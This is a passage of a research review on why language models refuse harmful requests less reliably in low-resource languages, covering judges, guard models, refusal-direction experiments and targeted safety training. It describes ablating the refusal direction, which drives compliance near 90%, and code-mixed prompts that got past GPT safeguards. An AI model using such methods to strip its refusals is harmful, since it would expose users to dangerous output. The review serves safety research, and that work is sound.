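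Incoherent answers cause a different error. Vij and colleagues found them more often in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. When asked in Telugu whether a man living in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, the model invented a film career for him, then switched to English and wrote about where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. This answer reveals no private information, but it doesn't show that the model protects privacy. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

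Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for answers that fail to help but don't refuse, and they count these separately from appropriate refusals. They found such answers often in African languages. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as safe will therefore make a model look safest in the languages it knows least. If the test instead counts every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, it will make the model look less safe in those languages than it is.

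### Judges, guard models and refusal detectors

Automatic judges can be unreliable in high-resource languages too. In the government test, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. They disagreed most often when the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, the judge approved an answer that mentioned legal considerations and then explained how to get a DNA test from another person's hair.

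Other judges often returned no verdict. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 as a judge, it returned no verdict for 63% of the unsafe prompts in English and 71% in African languages. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 5% and 36%. Dropping these cases would remove many of the most important prompts, and more of them in African languages than in English. If most of the failures were safety blocks, Gemini's figures also show that a model's safeguards can block more often in a low-resource language than in English.

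Guard models did poorly on the same prompts. Nearly half of them had an F1 of 53.1% or less in the African languages, when random guessing would give about 50% because half the prompts are unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while other guards flagged too many harmless ones. General-purpose models were often better, and AfriqueQwen3.5 9B reached 90.6%. Anyanwu and colleagues cite a similar pattern from UbuntuGuard, which tests whether models apply written safety policies in ten African languages. On that benchmark, models with broader training did better than those built for safety, and one model's F1 fell from 36.94 in English to 1.41.

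One remedy is to translate text into English before classifying it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which translating first detected toxic language better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. It can still fail when the harm depends on a local expression whose meaning is lost in translation.

Refusal detectors only classify whether an answer is a refusal, but they still have to handle the language it is written in. An existing multilingual detector scored below 70% on AfriGuard's prepared answers, while one that Azime and colleagues trained on their own data scored above 90%. The new detector also found more refusals in real model outputs in African languages, which they attribute partly to its ability to process longer answers.

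Another possible explanation for the new detector's good score is that it recognises unsafe prompts and ignores the answers. It reads both, but its training data pairs every unsafe prompt with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. If it does ignore the answers, it would mistake some harmful ones for refusals. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test it on unsafe prompts with compliant answers and safe prompts with refusals.

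### Harms that depend on local knowledge

Tests translated from English miss some harms. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss-20b in Hausa, in which the model described toxic local products as safe for people. A tester would have to know the products to check for this error or notice it.

Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 228 of their 400 requests specifically for Nigeria, on subjects such as political rumours on WhatsApp and stereotypes about ethnic groups. The models refused 52% of requests for dangerous instructions in both English and Pidgin. For political manipulation, they refused 40% in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. Requests for cultural stereotypes succeeded most often, and the models gave harmful answers to 44% of them in Pidgin. The models detected dangerous acts better than they detected harms that depend on relations between local groups.

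Ordinary speech can also resemble an attack, because many Nigerians switch between English and other languages within a sentence. In a study that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, prompts that mixed languages got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 40% of the time. Those models are old, but testing one language at a time would not show whether current models have the same weakness.

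Adapting a request to the local culture doesn't necessarily bring the model's internal representation of it closer to those of the harmful English requests used in safety training. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that literal translations and localised versions had similar internal representations, but both were only weakly related to the model's English representation of harm. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the weak relationship causes unsafe answers.

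### Benchmarks from the region

Even benchmarks with local content often start in English. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote their prompts in English first. For AfriGuard, the language model Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and prompts in English, Google Translate translated them, and native speakers corrected the results. This spared people from writing hundreds of harmful requests. The reviewers found nearly all the scenarios plausible, except in Wolof, where they found 85% plausible. But reviewers can only correct what the model generates, so they may never see harms that it leaves out.

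*LSR* instead uses requests written in the target language, as a native speaker might phrase them. The Amplify Initiative collected 8,091 adversarial queries from 155 experts in seven languages, including Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, but its purpose was to gather data rather than test models. TukaBench, another African benchmark, combines local jailbreak scenarios with harmless prompts, so it can also measure over-refusal.

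Uhura often appears in lists of African safety benchmarks, including the one in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. It tests models on science questions and truthfulness. A model could do well on it and still comply with harmful requests, so its results don't measure refusal.

### What local safety data adds

Local data can make a small guard model useful. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on their African data, and it performed about as well as ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger and needs much more compute to run. The review reports that in Singapore, a small moderation model trained on local categories of harm and local mixed-language text outperformed commercial systems. Adding straightforward translations to its training data made it worse.

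The quality of training data can matter more than its quantity. In a Hindi study that the review cites, 40,000 carefully filtered training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Azime and colleagues also trained chat models on prompts paired with suitable answers or refusals. This raised risk-handling scores in African languages from 50.5 to 73.9 for AfriqueQwen3.5 4B and from 50.3 to 68.7 for Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model. Language quality improved too, and the models gave more real refusals in place of incoherent answers. The test scenarios were new to the models but came from the same process as the training data. That data also included many English examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the African-language examples contributed.

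The form of the examples also mattered. In a second version, the model had to label the request as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm before answering. This helped Tiny Aya Earth almost as much as the plain examples, but it lowered AfriqueQwen's score from 50.5 to 38.5. Even with the plain examples, AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding in African languages fell from 58.2 to 47.8.

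## Whether languages share one refusal direction

A model that rarely refuses in Yoruba may have no mechanism for refusing in that language, or it may have one that Yoruba requests fail to activate. Developers would have to train a missing mechanism, but they might only need to strengthen the signal to an inactive one. To find out which is true, researchers have computed the refusal direction (the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests) from prompts in one language and tested it in others.

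### The claim of a universal direction

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, makes the broadest claim. They built a dataset called PolyRefuse by translating Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. For each language, they computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and kept 572 harmful prompts for testing. They translated the models' answers back into English and used the guard model WildGuard to classify whether each answer complied with the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each of three models complied with in seven of the 14 languages.

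| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |

The researchers then removed the direction from the activations, purely as a measurement, and counted the remaining refusals. If a model stops refusing in Korean once a direction computed from English prompts is removed, its Korean refusals must depend on that direction.

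Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in every language, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. In the three models in the table, compliance was near or above 90% in every language where the model had normally refused. Even in Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%.

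General damage to the model doesn't explain the drop in refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the direction cut the refusal rate in English from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing two other candidate directions left the refusal rate at 100% and 55% and harmed the model's general abilities more.

Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Gemma's compliance fell to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

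The claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. Directions computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly, though less so in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do. It is unclear which languages qualify as safety-aligned. The PolyRefuse study highlights compliance rates above 10% as a sign of vulnerability, yet it treats Thai as safety-aligned in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 21% of the Thai prompts.

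*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar transfer between English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. This suggests that languages can share a refusal direction outside ordinary chat models too, but it isn't evidence about low-resource languages, because LLaDA was trained mainly on English, Chinese and code.

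### Why models fail despite a shared direction

If the direction is the same everywhere, a model should refuse equally well everywhere. The PolyRefuse researchers explain the gap by how clearly the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a prompt's average distance to the other prompts in its group, and b is its average distance to prompts in the other group. With a = 2 and b = 4, the score is 0.5. With a = 2 and b = 2.5, it is 0.2, because the groups nearly overlap.

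In Llama-3.1-8B, the average silhouette score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Chinese and Thai, as the explanation predicts. Yoruba's score of 0.32 doesn't fit, because it was higher than German's 0.22 although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts lie close to one another, which raises the score even if they are not far from the harmless ones. If so, the score is a poor measure of what makes a model refuse.

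A further test gives the explanation stronger support. The activations for harmful prompts that the models answered lay between those for harmless prompts and those for harmful prompts they refused. When the researchers shifted the answered prompts' activations towards the refused ones, the models refused at least 75% of them in each of six languages. The signal in those cases was evidently present but too weak. The six languages did not include Yoruba.

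### Three more low-resource languages and a ceiling problem

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so the Yoruba results might not hold for other low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian is in class 3 of Joshi's classification, above Yoruba in class 2, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1. Ivanova could use knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to partly check the machine translations, though this helped least with Bashkir.

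In the tests, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Any answer that wasn't a refusal counted as compliance, so the figures for Bashkir and Tajik probably include incoherent answers as well as harmful ones.

High starting rates make it difficult to compare the effects of removing a direction. After Ivanova removed the English direction, compliance rose by 75 percentage points in Belarusian but by only 10 in Bashkir. Bashkir could not have risen by more than 12 points, because it started at 87.9%. Ivanova therefore divided each rise by the largest rise possible:

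Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For Belarusian, this gives (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 / 0.753, or almost exactly 1. For Bashkir, it gives (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.098 / 0.121, or 0.81. A value of 1 means removing the direction eliminated every refusal, and 0 means it changed nothing. The English direction therefore accounts for most of the few refusals the model produces in Bashkir.

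The table gives Δ for every combination of languages, based on Ivanova's compliance rates.

| Direction computed from | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |

The Belarusian refusal direction works almost as well as the English one in both English and Belarusian, so a low-resource language can still provide a useful direction. The Bashkir and Tajik directions have little effect in either Bashkir or Tajik, the languages they come from.

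Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very high compliance don't reliably change refusal in any language tested. This goes a little too far, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (63% of the possible rise) and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%. A control with random directions would help show whether these increases reflect a real refusal signal or a general disturbance of the model.

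Δ also becomes unstable when compliance has little room to rise. Tajik compliance started at 92.0%, so only about 46 of the 572 prompts led to refusals, and judging five answers differently would shift Δ by 0.11. The −1.30 for Bashkir reflects a drop in compliance of only 15.7 percentage points, from 87.9% to 72.2%. Belarusian's 0.13 in Bashkir may reflect no effect, since the 95% interval for compliance after removal (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the starting rate.

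Adding the English direction avoids the ceiling, because compliance that starts high has plenty of room to fall. It lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The refusal rate in Tajik still rose from 8% to 57%. These rates cover only harmful prompts. Since adding a refusal direction usually makes a model refuse harmless requests too, some of the increase may be indiscriminate refusal.

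### How much of the English signal remains in African languages

Researchers can test what a direction does by removing it, or they can compare directions without changing the model. Abigail Oppong and colleagues took the second approach for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains a literal and a localised version of each harmful prompt. Native speakers produced the literal version by correcting a machine translation of an English prompt, and the localised version by rewording it as people in their community would put it. The changes could be small. In one Swahili prompt about opening a fake bank account, the localised version replaces *bandia*, the standard word for "fake", with the colloquial *feki*.

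For each language, the researchers subtracted average activations on harmless texts from those on harmful prompts. They then measured how much of the English difference was present in the other language's difference:

retained component = 100 · (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

Suppose r_en is (4, 0) and r_lang is (1, 3). The dot product of r_lang with r_en is 4, and that of r_en with itself is 16, so the retained component is 4/16, or 25%. Harmful prompts in the other language move a quarter as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A negative value means they move the opposite way. The table gives the results for the literal prompts at layer 16.

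| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where localised prompts gave almost the same result, 27.7%. Native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

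The retained component equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths, so a low percentage can mean a different direction, a weaker signal in the same direction, or both. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.46, so the Swahili difference must have been about 59% as long as the English one. Even if the two had pointed in the same direction, the retained component would have been only about 59%.

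In this study, low values mostly reflect different directions, because the cosine similarities in the other 11 cases were between −0.15 and 0.14. But part of that difference may come from the harmless texts, which came from different collections. The English texts were from a dataset of safety prompts, the Twi texts from a parallel English-Twi collection, and the rest from the Aya instruction dataset. Subtracting them from the harmful prompts leaves differences in subject and style as well as in harm. If the differences in subject and style vary between languages, they lower the similarity even when the model represents harm identically.

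Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a standard refusal. The average was about 1%, which they take as evidence that requests rarely reach the refusal mechanism. This probably understates refusal. In one of the paper's examples, Llama declines the Swahili request for a fake bank account by saying it cannot open bank accounts. A list of typical openings such as *samahani* ("sorry") could miss such an answer.

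### What geometry alone can show

Ivanova's results show that the angle between two languages' refusal directions can be a misleading measure of what they share. Removing the English direction, taken from layer 30, eliminated 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir, even though the Bashkir direction at that layer was at almost a right angle to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Tajik direction was also nearly at a right angle to the English one, but removing it still weakened refusal in English.

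One reason may be that the estimate of a direction is poor in a language where the model rarely refuses. Suppose a model's activation has three numbers. Refusing raises the first by 2, alarming English words raise the second by 1, and alarming Bashkir words raise the third by 1. If the model refuses every harmful request in English, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (2, 1, 0). If it also refused every harmful request in Bashkir, the difference for Bashkir would be (2, 0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two would be 0.8. If it refuses only 10% of them, the Bashkir difference is (0.2, 0, 1), and the similarity falls to 0.18. The refusal mechanism is the same in both cases, but at the 10% rate the Bashkir estimate mostly reflects vocabulary.

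The PolyRefuse procedure reduces this problem by discarding harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse, but in a language like Tajik this would leave few prompts to average.

The measured similarity between refusal directions also depends on the layer. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A comparison at one fixed layer, such as layer 16 in the study of African languages, could miss similarity at other layers.

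High similarity between languages also does not guarantee equally reliable refusal. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that reasons before it answers. In the middle layers, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. This suggests that the model represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, but it refuses less reliably in the five Indian ones.

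They trace the gap to what happens after the model recognises harm. In every layer, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly at a right angle to the harm direction. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. English and each Indian language shared five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in layer 11, but at most two in the last layer. The languages therefore seem to share the recognition of harm but not the steps that turn it into a refusal.

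The shared signal can still help a model refuse harmful requests. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of the answer, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests it had answered before, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

Similarity does sometimes predict transfer. *PRISM* (2026) computed directions for breaking rules about tool use rather than for refusal. Transfer was strongest between Spanish and Portuguese, where cosine similarities were 0.83 to 0.95, and weakest for English and Hindi, where they were 0.41 to 0.82. In Llama, the Hindi direction reduced violations in Hindi by 39.6 percentage points, while directions from other languages reduced them by only 5.4. All these languages have plenty of digital text, so the estimates were probably more reliable than those for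 Bashkir.

### Present but too weak

A better test of whether a language shares the harm signal is whether an existing direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in that language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran this test in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, after extending PolyRefuse to 23 languages. They pooled prompts from ten high-resource languages to compute one direction for each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B).

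The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The pooled direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along the direction, so fewer of them reached the level at which a model refuses. Adding the direction restored many refusals, although it had to be added more strongly in these languages.

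The averages hide cases such as Yoruba, where Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals had little to do with harm. The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers in this study, whereas WildGuard's labels in the original PolyRefuse tests imply that the same model refused only 26% of the harmful Yoruba prompts.

Aziz and colleagues then developed a fix. A small classifier reads the activations and decides whether a prompt is harmful. The system adds the refusal direction for harmful prompts and removes it for others. With the threshold set using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

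The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were prompts the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were prompts the classifier had correctly flagged but the model still answered after the system added the direction. A weak signal is therefore only part of the problem in Qwen, and something after the point of intervention must also stop the signal from producing a refusal, as in Sarvam-30B.

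### Where the results conflict

Ivanova's results extend the universality claim to new languages more than they contradict it. In both studies, the English direction affected refusal in every language tested, and directions from languages with very high compliance transferred poorly. However, the PolyRefuse study describes the directions as roughly parallel in all its languages, including Yoruba, while Ivanova found that the Yoruba direction diverged substantially from the English one. The model sizes differed (7 billion parameters against 14 billion for Qwen2.5), which may explain the discrepancy.

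The results for Swahili and Amharic conflict more seriously, because Oppong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as did Aziz and colleagues. A small retained component is compatible with a high AUC. If harmful prompts in a language move only a tenth as far as English ones but all move consistently, the direction can still separate them from harmless prompts. But the retained component for Amharic in Llama is negative (−7.4%), which means that harmful prompts scored lower along the English direction than harmless texts did. That should give an AUC below 0.5, yet Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance in every low-resource language.

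Aziz and colleagues provide the more convincing evidence. They translated the same harmless prompts into every language, which avoids differences between text collections, and they showed that adding the direction changes the models' behavior. The two studies also used different layers and somewhat different reference directions, so repeating the LoDNA comparison with matched harmless prompts would be a useful check.

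A disagreement about causes is easier to resolve because the two studies measure separation differently. The PolyRefuse researchers blame poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, based on the silhouette score, which uses distances across all dimensions. Aziz and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt remain separable, based on the AUC, which uses a single direction. Both findings can be correct, since two groups can overlap in most dimensions and still differ clearly along one.

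The results for Twi, Hausa, Bashkir and Tajik do not conflict, because only one of these studies tested each language. Nobody has yet reported how removing or adding the English direction affects refusals in Twi or Hausa.

### Training the pathways that languages share

If languages share part of the refusal mechanism, training could concentrate on that part. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried this with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using English and nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Nepali. They looked for connected neurons instead of a direction:

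1. **Find safety neurons.** For each language, they scored how much every neuron contributed to refusals of 802 harmful requests. They took the top 3% in each layer and discarded those that also ranked highly for answers to 1,000 ordinary requests.
2. **Link neurons that are active together.** They connected two safety neurons in neighbouring layers if both tended to be active on the same harmful requests, and more so than on ordinary ones.
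3. **Link neurons that affect each other.** They set a neuron to its average activation on ordinary requests and connected it to any safety neuron in the next layer that changed unusually strongly.
4. **Compare with English.** The resulting chains of neurons are a language's safety pathways. Those that also appear in English are the shared pathways.

To test whether the shared pathways matter, the researchers replaced the activations of the neurons in them with averages from ordinary requests. On AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 31.4% to 52.7%, and Qwen3-8B's from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to random pathways of equal size changed the rates by about 0.2 percentage points. Surprisingly, replacing all of Qwen3-8B's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised its rate less, to 82.7%. The size of the rise is therefore only a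 rough guide to how much each part contributes.

For training, Miao and colleagues paired harmful requests with safe answers in English and translated both into the other languages. They updated only the parameters that belong to the English safety pathways:

θ′ = θ − η · m · gradient

Here θ is a parameter, η is the step size, and m is 1 for parameters on the pathways and 0 for all others. Less than 1% of the parameters changed. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe before and after training. MultiJail is another multilingual set of harmful requests. The averages cover English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

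| Model and test | Bengali, before | Bengali, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 40.1 | 2.1 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 24.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 49.5 | 10.8 | 37.8 | 5.7 | 34.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 6.7 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 20.3 | 4.1 | 14.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 2.3 |

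The choice of pathways explains only part of these large gains. An earlier method that trains individual safety neurons lowered Llama's averages almost as far, to 1.8% and 5.3%. In a test with 12 languages, training random pathways of the same size lowered Llama's rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 9.0%, while training the selected ones lowered it to 5.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the training examples. The selection mattered much more in Gemma, where training random pathways lowered the rate from 10.9% to 9.6% and training the selected ones lowered it to 2.5%.

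Safety also improved in languages that were missing from the training data. When the researchers left out one language at a time, Gemma's average rate on MultiJail in the omitted languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali's rate fell from 13.0% to 7.3% but was still the highest, and Afrikaans improved least, from 4.4% to 2.9%.

Training on English alone worked less consistently, so a shared pathway evidently doesn't remove the need for examples in other languages. English-only training lowered Gemma's rate on MultiJail to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% reached by training on all the languages. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% after multilingual training. It is unclear whether English-only training helped Qwen3-8B at all, because the paper's tables give starting rates on MultiJail ranging from 15.2% to 43.9%, and differences in the languages covered explain only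 part of that range.

The researchers measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless English requests that sound harmful. After training, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. Refusal rates on multilingual exam questions stayed below 0.6% in all three models. Because XSTest is in English and exam questions rarely sound dangerous, neither test measures how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful in other languages, such as a question in Swahili about how to kill a Python process.
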